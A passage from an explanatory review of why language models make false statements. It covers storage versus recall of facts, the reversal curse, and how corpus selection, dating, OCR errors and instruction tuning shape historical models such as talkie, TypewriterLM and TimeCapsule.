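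Uzunoglu and colleagues measured the effect on calibration by repeating the second stage of their chemistry training for three and five epochs on the same data. After one epoch, calibration error had been nearly flat across singleton rates. With more epochs, it grew with the singleton rate, and extra singletons no longer led to extra discoveries. The additional epochs helped when there were few singletons but hurt when there were many. These results concern correct formulas, so they don't show whether false ones became rarer.

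A few epochs should therefore barely change the theorem's guarantee, but many epochs weaken it by raising δ. Under the weaker guarantee, a model could invent fewer statements, if it falls back on sentences it has memorised, but it could also state its inventions more confidently. Repetition may also help a model retain facts that the corpus states only once or twice.

The theory does not explain errors about facts that a corpus states many times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, which usually appear in many places but which language models have been notorious for fabricating. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters that store titles must also store everything else.

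## Facts that are in the text but that the model cannot recall

A model can also produce a wrong answer when its corpus contains the right one. Suppose an 1871 county newspaper printed an obituary of a clergyman named Thomas Hale that gave his date of birth as 7 March 1812. A model trained on that newspaper may still give another date if someone asks when Hale was born.

A model trained on an obituary that says Thomas Hale was born on 7 March 1812 may never have stored the date, in which case it can't produce it except by luck, whatever the prompt. It may have stored the date but be able to produce it only in the original wording. If a user types in the obituary up to "was born on", the model continues with "7 March 1812", but if the user asks "When was Thomas Hale born?", it gives a wrong date. Or the model may be able to recall the date however the user words the question. Counting wrong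 answers doesn't show whether the model never stored the date or stored it but can't recall it. Anyone who has the corpus can find out by giving the model the obituary up to the date and checking how it continues.

Models trained on a single corpus are especially at risk of learning facts that they can recall only in the original wording. The web states a famous person's birthday thousands of times, in many different sentences. A narrow corpus may state Hale's birthday only once, and training for more epochs or adding a reprint of the obituary would only repeat the same sentence.

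### The artificial biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built a corpus in which they knew every fact and every sentence that stated it. They made up 100,000 people and randomly assigned each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A sixth attribute, the city of work, was the location of the employer's headquarters. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, the sentences always came in the same order, with the birth date first, and only the first sentence gave the person's name.

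Researchers trained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on a set of biographies, for 540 passes. It learned to predict the first token of each attribute with over 99 percent accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The model had read these people's biographies but no questions about them, and it answered 9.7 percent correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

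More than half of the 9.7 percent came from birth dates, which the model got right a third of the time. The birth date was the only attribute that directly followed the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and repeated the test:

| Biographies of each person in the corpus | Correct answers about the untested half |
|---|---|
| One wording, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
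| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their words. The basic biographies let the model predict an attribute without connecting it to the name. For example, the employer comes after the birth date, birth city, university and field of study, which together identify the person. Pretraining rewards correct predictions regardless of which information the model uses. A question supplies only the name, so a model that has learned to predict the employer from the other attributes lacks the information it needs. When the sentences come in several orders, the employer sometimes follows the name directly, and then the model can predict it only from the name.

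Probes on the model's activations supported this explanation. In the basic version, a probe identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. With five shuffled wordings, the probe was nearly always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

In one respect, the basic version of the experiment makes recall harder than a real corpus would. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some people, whom they called celebrities, several varied biographies, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with only one biography. A historical corpus has many people who are written about often, and the varied text about Gladstone may help a model recall facts about Hale. But the experiment also makes storage easier, because 540 passes give the model many chances to store each sentence, while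 a model that reads Hale's obituary once may not store his birthday at all.

### How much a small model can hold

A model might fail to store a fact because it lacks capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.3, measured this capacity in bits. Picking one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, so a model that always gives the right birth city must hold about that much information per person. They trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million people, calculated how many bits each model must hold to reach its accuracy, and divided by its number of parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the GPT-2 design stored about 1 bit per parameter.

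Mr. Chatterbox, the small Victorian model, has 340 million parameters and so would have room for 680 million bits at the higher rate. One artificial person takes up the following space:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
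| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer. The model must also store which of 160 million possible names are in use, and this adds about 3.6 bits per person here. Dividing 680 million bits by 51.2 bits per person gives room for about 13 million people.

To fill that capacity, the model would have to train on 13 million biographies of about 54 words each, 1,000 times over, or roughly 700 billion words in total. Mr. Chatterbox's corpus has 2.93 billion tokens. So for an obscure person in a small corpus, recall seems to be limited more by how often the text states a fact than by the number of parameters.

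Other text in the corpus also takes up space in the model. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful biographies with seven parts of text that carried no useful knowledge. When each useful fact was presented 100 times, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. When each was presented 1,000 times, the loss was much smaller. The 20-fold loss would leave Mr. Chatterbox with room for the biographies of only about 300,000 people.

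Even this estimate may overstate how many facts a model can store. The artificial biographies use about 300 sentence templates, so nearly all of a model's parameters can store facts. A model of Victorian prose also has to store vocabulary, grammar and style. Compressing a model to run on a laptop can also erase facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that compressing each parameter to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to four reduced capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

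### How recall develops during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of similar artificial people and tracked what the models learned. They wrote a new biography each time a person came up and tested the models on sentence templates they had not used in that person's training biographies, so a correct prediction required more than memorizing a sentence.

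The models quickly learned which values each attribute takes and how common they are, so they put a plausible university where a university belonged. For a long time after that, they made almost no progress in matching people to their own universities. Then they began to learn facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. A model that stops training on this plateau would produce well-formed biographies full of wrong details. Users of small historical models often see this kind of output, but nobody has shown that the plateau causes it.

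During the plateau, the models were learning the attention patterns they needed to recall facts. Attention determines which earlier tokens a language model draws on at each step. Zucchet and colleagues trained one model, saved its attention patterns at several stages, and trained new models from scratch using those patterns. The new models had no plateau when they used patterns saved after the original model's plateau. By then, the original model had learned to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute, which also let training corrections reach the parts of the model that process the name.

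Making some people much more common than others shortened the plateau, which adds to Allen-Zhu and Li's account by partly explaining why celebrities help. When a model is trained on a fact may also matter. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model does not retain facts it was trained on before the plateau ended, so a model that makes only one pass through its corpus could lose whatever came early. They got better results by training on a small group of people first and on everyone afterwards. As soon as the models could recall facts about people in their training data, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who weren't in it.

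### Storage and recall in large and small models

Allen-Zhu and Li inferred storage from models they had trained themselves. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a way to test finished models whose training text is secret. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most general models will have been trained on. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without showing the model the article. Two followed the article's order, and two reversed it by giving the later item and asking for the earlier one.

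The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Letting the models write out intermediate reasoning first cut this to 11 or 12 percent. Most of these models' errors on the test were failures of recall. Gemma3 1B, a small general model, had failed to store 85 percent of the facts. The 27-billion-parameter version had failed to store only 23 percent, but many more of its errors were failures of recall.

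TimeCapsule and Lüshi-1840 are about the size of Gemma3 1B, so failure to store facts is probably a larger problem for them than failure to recall them. The comparison is loose because Gemma was trained on far more text, including many restatements of facts in Wikipedia. Reasoning before answering also helps less when a model has stored few facts. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not directly recall, and at most 20 percent of those that they hadn't stored.

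Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. The definitions don't explain why recall was worse for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited. It could recall 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited.

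Calderon and colleagues found that the direction of a question made a difference, but its wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The result on wording does not contradict the findings from the artificial biographies, because Allen-Zhu and Li varied the training text, while Calderon and colleagues varied the questions they put to models already trained on very diverse text.

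### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7 percent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", but only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name and asked for the description, as in "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" This failure, the reversal curse, also occurred when the training sentences put the name first and the questions gave the description. The model then gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

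Training on 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order, did not help. The model could follow the logic, since models can readily answer in either direction when the prompt contains the original sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure at about the same time in models trained from scratch, so it is relevant to single-corpus models.

Training from left to right can leave a model unable to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the text states it. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence that runs from A to B trains the model to predict B after A, but does not directly train it to predict A after B. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training models from scratch on text about artificial families. From "A is the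 father of B", a model could learn to answer "Who is the son of A?", which keeps A before B. It did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", which reverses the order, even though that question reuses the word "father". The gap almost disappeared for facts about jobs, which the corpus stated in both orders. The study covers only a few kinds of relation and uses sentences made from templates, so the effects may differ in size in natural prose.

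Some newer remedies leave the reversed fact out of the training text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Although these sentences contain no information about whom Alice married, fine-tuning with them raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from near zero to about 50 percent. Ma and colleagues also proved that the method works in a simplified one-layer model, and they hope it will help models learn general rules.

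Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give reason for caution about that hope. They compared training methods that reduce the curse and found that these worked only when the model was trained to predict the item it would later have to supply. The evidence suggested that models then store the two directions as separate entries, rather than as one fact they can read both ways. The sentence about Alice fits this finding, since it requires the model to predict "Alice".

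The reversal curse is weaker in current general models but still present. In tests by Calderon and colleagues on facts GPT-5 had stored, the model correctly answered 82.9 percent of questions in the article's order and 74 percent of reversed ones. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine points to two. When given a list of possible answers, models did no worse on reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store the connection in both directions and fail only to recall it. However, the list puts the right answer in the prompt, so a model may be able to check each option by working forward from it.

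A model trained on a single corpus has fewer chances to read a fact in both orders. For example, a clergy directory might list each man's name followed by his parish. A model trained on it might say where Thomas Hale served but invent a name when asked who was rector of his parish, although the same line answers both questions.

### A general model adapted to software documentation

Organisations often give a general model specialist knowledge by fine-tuning it on their own documents. Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-chat and 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. They trained the model for four epochs with a method that reduces computation by adjusting only some of the parameters, in this case 1.16 percent.

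On test questions very similar to those in training, the model was right about 80 percent of the time. That figure includes the 38 percent of all its answers that were correct but added extra details. GPT-4 graded the answers and counted one as correct with extras only if the additions were relevant, so some of the added details may have been false.

Porwal and colleagues then tested 39 names of functions and settings that were probably new to the model. The meaning of 23 was easy to guess from the name, as with "add_data". The other 16 had uncommon names, such as "test_cache". The model could describe 20 of the 23 guessable ones but only 3 of the 16 uncommon ones. They then gave it descriptions of the ones it could describe and asked for the names. It produced 9 of the 20 guessable names and none of the 3 uncommon ones.

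The study reports this last result as 0 percent retrieval, but it rests on only three names, because the model had already failed on the other 13. The more informative result is that the model couldn't describe most of the uncommon functions. Asking for a name from its description may also reverse their order in the training text, so the reversal curse could explain some of the failures. A further test suggests that the model had learned little even about the guessable names. It picked the right name from a list of similar ones for only one of the nine it had just produced unaided.

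Porwal and colleagues note that their dataset was small and that they tested only the smallest Llama-2 model. Their results also may not carry over to training from scratch. Fine-tuning had to fit new names into parameters that already held a great deal of other knowledge, and it could change only a small part of those parameters. A single-corpus model instead learns its vocabulary and facts together, over billions of tokens. The study is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning on a few unfamiliar facts than about historical models.

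### Rewriting the corpus

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting pretraining text in several ways, especially text that contains rare but important facts. They suggest using a small language model for this, since a model can rephrase a fact it has not learned. Rewriting could also ease the shortage of historical text. Five versions of TypewriterLM's 54-billion-token corpus would come to 270 billion tokens. But rewriting, like extra epochs, adds no information about people the corpus never mentions.

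Using a model to generate training text can also introduce new errors. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama, a general model, write more natural biographies from the same artificial profiles. In their printed example, Anya Briar Forger's profile contains only the six attributes. Llama's biography adds that she is a renowned social media strategist and a marketing manager, grew up in Princeton, and loves reading and travel. They regenerated biographies until all six attributes were present, but this check doesn't catch added details.

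Those additions are harmless when the person is imaginary, but if a rewriting model added that Thomas Hale loved travel, the historical model would learn it as readily as his date of birth. Anyone who searched the rewritten corpus would find a sentence that supports the claim. Builders who rewrite a corpus therefore need to keep the original and check claims against it. The rise from 9.7 to 96.6 percent does not measure the damage such additions might do, because a program wrote those biographies from templates and could not add facts. The test questions also covered only the six attributes, so an invented hobby would not have lowered the score.

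A modern general model used as the rewriter for a historical model can also cause temporal leakage, because it may explain an old term with later knowledge or replace it with a modern one. A rewriter trained only on text from before the cutoff would avoid this, but existing historical models are weak and prone to inventing facts themselves.

Some alternatives don't need a model to write new sentences. In the artificial biographies, shuffling the same six sentences into five orders raised accuracy to 70 percent. Real prose is harder to shuffle, because phrases like "he" and "the following year" refer to earlier text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases in their normal order. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better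 on reversed questions than models trained the ordinary way. The method doubles the number of training tokens without adding new claims.

Another option is to mark the most informative documents. In the experiment where useless text cut capacity by a factor of 20, putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The builders of a historical model could mark biographical dictionaries and encyclopedias without changing their text. Markers would leave the model more room to store facts, but would not help it recall them in a new wording.

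## Choices made in selecting, dating and transcribing the text

A corpus reflects many decisions even if nobody rewrites the text. Libraries chose which books to buy and keep, and companies chose which ones to scan. Software turned the page images into text, and the model's builders chose which documents to include and what date to give each one. Any of these steps can lead a model to state something false, even if every author in the corpus was right.

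### Selection

Grigorian and Yaghoobian collected 136,302 documents for TimeCapsule from the Internet Archive, a free online library. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37 percent of them, periodicals 16 percent, and science under 2 percent. These are shares of documents rather than words, so a two-page bill counts as much as a three-volume novel. Across the corpus, "he", "him" and "his" occur about five times as often as "she" and "her" (218 million times versus 43.7 million).

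A model that matched these proportions would use a masculine pronoun about five times in six. That would accurately describe the collected print but not Victorian society, since women made up slightly more than half of Britain's population. The false picture of society comes from adding up many sentences that may each be true. Pronouns are also a poor way to count people. Legal text is a large part of this corpus, and under an Act of 1850, masculine words in British statutes covered women too.

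Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately keep the pronoun imbalance, a policy they call archival honesty. They argue that correcting it would falsify the record of who held power. This is a good reason not to swap pronouns in old books, but the ratio also depends on which texts the builders collected. Suppose Victorian legal documents contain 20 masculine pronouns for each feminine one, and Victorian novels contain two. A collection of authentic texts would have an overall ratio of about 4.3 to one if half of its pronouns came from novels, and 2.8 to one if three quarters did.

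The corpus also mentions India more often than Ireland or Scotland, mostly as a place for the British to govern, trade with, convert or defend. Because the text is in English, it leaves out whatever Indians wrote about British rule in Bengali or Urdu. The exact counts are somewhat doubtful. The paper gives 148,223 mentions of London in 16 billion words, or one in every 108,000 words, which seems far too few for mostly British publications. The count may cover only part of the corpus.

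TypewriterLM depends even more heavily on a single collection. Nearly 98 percent of its text comes from books that Google scanned at Harvard's library, described in *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025). The full collection lists 1,075,899 volumes, and the public release contains the 983,004 that appear to be out of copyright. Model builders then keep only the English text, which discards half of the collection, according to *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer version.

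Luo and colleagues kept only the Harvard books with OCR quality scores above 92, although the collection's average is about 88. They also deleted any remaining paragraph shorter than 100 characters, to remove scanning debris. This rule would have deleted a clergy directory entry such as "Hale, Rev. Thomas, b. 7 March 1812" if the software had treated it as a paragraph. The model might then invent a birth date for Hale, even though the original book gave the correct one.

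Some limits on a corpus have little to do with history. Levine and colleagues ended talkie's corpus at 1930 because works up to that year are out of copyright in the United States. They chose English because they are native speakers and checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents. A user who treats the model as representative of 1930 is therefore seeing only the part of that world that was in English, in print and free to copy. In *History LLMs*, a discussion thread that iamwil started in 2025, a commenter quotes a related caution about Ranke-4B, that published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints".

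Selection can also introduce hindsight into a corpus, and a date filter can't detect it because every text was written before the cutoff. Later generations are more likely to preserve and scan the letters of a chemist whose theory succeeded than those of a rival whose theory failed. A model trained on the surviving letters might then favour the successful theory, and a researcher could mistake this for predictive ability.

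### Editions and repeated pages

Many old books exist in several editions, and dataset builders often remove near-duplicates so that a model doesn't train on the same text too many times. Cargnelutti and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each volume from overlapping strings of seven characters. They grouped volumes with the same fingerprint, then separated those that differed in language or by 15 percent or more in length. This left 41,366 surplus volumes, about 4 percent of the collection, which they listed rather than deleted so that each user of the data can decide whether to keep them.

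Under this method, two editions count as duplicates if their text is almost identical. Suppose the second edition of the clergy directory corrects Hale's year of birth from 1813 to 1812 and changes little else. A builder who keeps only one edition decides which year the model learns, probably without knowing that the editions differ. Keeping both gives the model the error and its correction with about equal weight.

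Scanning errors also change how often a fact appears in the training data. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found and removed nearly two million repeated pages within volumes. The most extreme case was a *Memoir of Isaac Richardson*, in which 560 of the 692 page scans were repeats. A training set built from the raw scans would have included parts of Richardson's life several times, regardless of his importance.

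### How later knowledge gets past a date

To enforce a cutoff, builders need a date for every document, which they usually take from the library catalogue. Cargnelutti and colleagues could find a usable date for only 68 percent of Harvard's volumes. Some records had missing digits, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the nineteenth century. The researchers also set aside periodicals, because the dates in those records tend to cover the whole series rather than give the year of a single volume.

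Temporal leakage can occur even when the catalogue is accurate. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin added it to *On the Origin of Species* in the fifth edition of 1869. If a corpus builder dates an 1872 copy by the work's first publication in 1859, a model with a cutoff of 1860 will learn a phrase that did not exist by then. The error is easy to miss because nothing in the copy would look modern to a reader today.

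Levine and colleagues also warn about modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Libraries add stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, and websites add web addresses and formatting codes. Most of these additions contain little information about events after the book was written, but an editor's introduction can summarise a century of them.

The leaks that Luo and colleagues could trace came from periodicals. They had filtered Harvard's volumes by the main date in each record, which for a series can be the year it began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so its later volumes passed a filter set at 1913. One of them describes the republic of Czecho-Slovakia, "declared October 18, 1918". The *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789, brought in a passage about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both events appeared in answers from versions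 of TypewriterLM.

The answer about Czechoslovakia also gets the date wrong. The model dated the republic to 27 November 1918, while the volume on minerals gives 18 October, when the Czechoslovak leaders abroad issued their declaration of independence. The usual founding date is 28 October, when the leaders in Prague proclaimed the state. The training text was not supposed to cover the event at all. Removing the leaked volume would have removed this later knowledge, but it would not have fixed whatever process produced "27 November".

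### Three ways of filtering

The builders of talkie, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B each tried to stop later knowledge from entering, and they relied on different evidence.

Levine and colleagues built a classifier that classifies documents by their n-grams, which are runs of a few consecutive words. For example, "the United Nations Security Council" would suggest a text from after 1945. This method can catch a modern document with a false date, but it accepts or rejects each document as a whole. If a novel from 1890 has a short introduction from 1950, the classifier must either let in the introduction or reject the novel along with it.

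Luo and colleagues combined catalogue dates with rules that delete library stamps and mottoes, catalogue numbers, donor notes, web addresses, and title-page lines giving prices and publishers' addresses. The rules preserve the rest of the book, but they remove only what someone thought to write a rule for. They also delete some genuine period text, including the books' prices.

For Ranke-4B, the developer Daniel Göttlich wrote in iamwil's thread that his team drops documents whose date is uncertain in the source and uses the latest date when several are possible. During training, they also check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it. Using the latest date would exclude a series that ran from 1882 to 1931, including its valid volumes from the 1890s. It would not catch a record that gives a single wrong date with no sign of doubt.

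| Model | Main defence | Later knowledge that still appeared |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | classifier that judges whole documents by their n-grams | Roosevelt's presidency (in an earlier version), the United Nations, the division of Germany |
| TypewriterLM | catalogue dates, plus rules that delete stamps and other additions | Czechoslovakia (1918), the International Labour Organization (1919), the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (in an earlier version) |
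| Ranke-4B | doubtful dates dropped, latest possible date used, checks during training | Göttlich names none and gives no figures |

The table can't show which filter works best. Luo and colleagues asked several models about historical events and counted answers that contained some correct information beyond what the question supplied. The chat version of talkie gave such answers for 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of events after it. For the version of TypewriterLM with more tuning data, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. The rate after the cutoff was therefore about 1.7 percent of the rate before it for talkie, and about 3 percent for TypewriterLM. TypewriterLM's lower raw figure doesn't prove that its corpus is cleaner, because a model that recalls little overall will also show few signs of leaked text. The percentages after the cutoff also represent only about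 nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, and some of those answers could be lucky guesses.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that no year after 1875 appears anywhere in the TimeCapsule corpus, and they take this as confirmation that it contains no later text. But later text can lack a year, as does the scanning label "Digitized by Google", which an earlier release of the model reproduced. The reported absence is also surprising because astronomers before 1875 were already writing about the transit of Venus due in 1882. A complete lack of later years would suggest that some genuine Victorian text was missing.

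Separating a book's main text from the pages around it would let a dataset builder drop a modern introduction or foreword and keep the novel. Lowry-Duda and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out title pages, forewords, indexes and similar pages, which average about 14 per book. However, removing these pages would also remove the author's own preface, and footnotes added later would remain because they sit among the main text. The classifier can also mistake the opening pages for the start of the main text when the OCR software misreads a handwritten catalogue number.

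### From page images to text

Levine and colleagues tested how much OCR errors matter by training models on different transcriptions of text from before 1931. They report what they call learning efficiency, averaged over 63 evaluations, with human transcription set at 100 percent. For the same amount of computing, models trained on raw OCR text reached 30 percent. Cleaning that text with regular expressions (search-and-replace rules for patterns of characters) raised the figure to 68 percent in their chart and about 70 percent in their text.

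They illustrate the damage with a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which the software read "Emerald City" as "Emerald Cit4". Errors like this make the model use some of its capacity to predict noise, but they rarely create a false belief, because "Cit4" is not a factual claim. The 30 percent figure therefore shows that poor transcription makes models weaker overall, but not how many of their false statements come from misread pages.

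A misread digit is different because the result still looks plausible. Suppose Hale's obituary, printed in November 1871, gives his birth as 7 March 1812 and his age as 59. OCR software sometimes confuses 1 and 7. If it reads 1812 as 1872, a simple check would find the mistake, because Hale would be born the year after his obituary. But if it reads "7 March" as "1 March", he is still 59 in November 1871, and nothing else in the obituary conflicts with the new date. Pretraining then rewards the model for predicting "1 March". That answer is corpus-supported, even though it is false and the newspaper never printed it.

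Quality scores can't catch a misread digit in a date. Cargnelutti and colleagues give two scores for Harvard's books, one supplied by Google and one they computed with OCRoscope, a program that uses language detection to judge whether passages look like valid text. "1 March 1812" looks just as valid as "7 March 1812". Even an accuracy score based on the original page would give little warning, because it counts an error in "the" the same as an error in a date, which matters far more. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a page of 2,000 characters still has about two errors.

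Misread digits can also cause a filter for later text to remove valid articles. In Kocur's Polish encyclopedia, OCR turned 1289 into 1989, so a rule that rejected any article mentioning a year after the cutoff would have removed a sound article on medieval history.

Cleaning rules can delete facts too. Lowry-Duda and colleagues removed 434 million page numbers by checking the top and bottom five lines of each page and deleting any line of at most eight characters that contained a digit and at most one non-digit. The rule worked well on ordinary prose, where it removed about one number per page. But in *The American Ready Reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables, it removed 8.7 per page, because the OCR software had put each table cell on its own line. About 13,000 books lost at least three numbers per page. In a table of deaths by town, deleting one figure could leave the next town's figure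 in its place, and a model would learn a false number from a correctly printed page. Neither talkie nor TypewriterLM was trained on this version of the text, which came out after both.

Newer transcription software uses vision-language models, which take an image as input and generate text. Luo and colleagues cite studies that find them promising for historical documents, and Levine and colleagues agree that they are more accurate than older OCR. But Levine and colleagues also found that these models tend to insert modern facts into the transcription. Their paper gives no rate or example. Where the print is faint, a model fills the gap with words that are likely given its training text, which is mostly modern. It might, for example, turn a smudged reference to "the Great War" into "the First World War", where older OCR would more likely have produced a string of symbols.

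These insertions are harder to find than ordinary OCR errors because they are fluent, and they would raise a score that measures whether text looks valid. They are also a form of temporal leakage that no date filter can catch, since the page is old and its catalogue record is right. A commenter in iamwil's thread describes a similar problem in transcriptions of eighteenth-century manuscripts, where even the best models seem to modernise the wording. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the problem extends to other documents. Levine and colleagues are building a transcription system from historical data, which should at least fill gaps with words from the right period.

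### Faults of quality and choices between sound texts

More careful work would correct much of this. A volume from after 1918 has a true date of publication, and anyone who looks at Hale's obituary can see whether the digit is a 7. Such cases have a right answer, and the only obstacle to finding it is the work of checking nearly 400 million pages.

Wordsworth's long poem *The Prelude* exists in two authentic versions, both carefully edited by scholars. He finished a version in thirteen books in 1805, but it was not published until 1926. He kept revising the poem for decades, and a version in fourteen books appeared just after his death in 1850. A model trained on the 1805 version will answer that the poem has thirteen books, while a model trained on the 1850 version will answer fourteen. Better scanning would not resolve the disagreement, because each answer is correct for its version.

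The earlier version, written in 1805 and first published in 1926, can also reasonably be given either date. A builder who wants a model of what readers could have known in 1913 should date it to 1926 and leave it out, while one who wants a model of how people wrote in 1805 should date it to 1805 and include it. Either choice misleads users who have the other purpose in mind. Including both versions does not avoid the decision, because the model's answer will then depend on how many copies of each the corpus contains.

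Builders disagree about what counts as a fault in the text. Levine and colleagues want to remove OCR noise because it slows learning. Grigorian and Yaghoobian removed some of it but kept uneven OCR patterns because, in their view, these reflect the condition of the surviving archive.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues label most of the text in their version of the Harvard collection instead of deleting it. They mark languages, repeated paragraphs and the pages around the main text, so that users can make their own selection rather than accept a "global editorial decision". This makes the choices visible and reversible, which would help anyone trying to explain a model's answer. Someone must still choose before training, because the model receives only one selection of text. A user who later asks it how many books *The Prelude* has will see the answer without the labels.

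## Interpretations added when the model is taught to answer questions

After choosing the corpus, the model's builders must also choose example answers for instruction tuning, and each answer reflects someone's judgment about what is correct. Where the corpus allows more than one reading, the model may later present the chosen reading as though the text stated it directly.

This training raised scores on Luo and colleagues' test of historical events. Under their stricter standard, which also required the right year, the base version of talkie succeeded on 2.9 percent of the events before its cutoff and the chat version on 34.5 percent. TypewriterLM rose from 0.9 percent to 3.6 or 6.2 percent, depending on which set of pairs its builders used. Much of the increase probably comes from learning what an answer looks like. But talkie's builders also tuned it on encyclopedias and on conversations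 with a modern model, and either could have supplied facts, so the scores don't separate what the tuning helped the model recall from what it added.

### No vehicles in the park

Suppose a corpus contains one park ordinance, "No vehicles in the park", and nothing else about the park or what counts as a vehicle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar rule famous in 1958 by asking whether it covered bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. The model's builders write tuning pairs that treat bicycles as vehicles. When a user asks what the ordinance says about bicycles, the model answers, "It says that bicycles are not allowed," although that interpretation came from the tuning pairs and not the ordinance.

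That answer is wrong about the text. The ordinance's five words don't include "bicycles." Competent readers can disagree about the separate question of whether the rule covers bicycles. One reader points out that a bicycle carries a person on wheels, while another thinks the rule exists to keep heavy traffic away from people on foot. If a court decides that bicycles are vehicles, that settles the dispute for this park, but the ordinance still doesn't contain the word "bicycles."

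| Answer | As a report of the wording | On whether bicycles are vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| "It says that bicycles are not allowed" | false | takes one side without showing it |
| "It bans vehicles, and a bicycle is a vehicle" | accurate | takes one side openly |
| "It bans vehicles and does not mention bicycles" | accurate | takes no side |

The corpus implies a ban on bicycles only if a bicycle is a vehicle, and here that premise comes from the tuning pairs. Someone who searches the pretraining text for the source of the model's answer will find the ordinance and may think it confirms the answer.

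English judges faced a similar question about whether a bicycle was a "carriage". Courts held that it was under a law against furious driving, in *Taylor v Goodwin* (1879), but not for the purposes of a road toll, in *Williams v Ellis* (1880). A large corpus of Victorian print may well contain both decisions, but a few tuning pairs could make the model give only one answer.

According to Malwarebytes' *researchers built a chatbot that only knows the world before 1931* (2026), David Duvenaud, one of talkie's builders, suggested using a historical model to examine how people of the time might have interpreted laws. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes judges who look for the ordinary meaning of a legal text, either to the public today or to the public when the law was enacted. A historical model looks well suited to finding the meaning at enactment, provided that its reading of a word such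 as "vehicle" comes from the period and not from whoever wrote the question-and-answer pairs used to train it.

### How talkie learned to answer

Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made instruction pairs, because these would have given talkie modern knowledge, a modern style and modern expectations of a chat assistant. They began with old books that have a regular structure: etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. Their examples include *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* (1914). Such books are easy to convert into requests and responses. For instance, a dictionary entry for "vehicle" could become the answer to "What is a vehicle?" Levine and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on such pairs.

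Next, they generated prompts for common tasks, such as summarising a document, answering direct questions and keeping a conversation coherent over several turns. The model responded to these prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judged the responses. Training then made the judge's preferred responses more likely. On prompts held back from training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

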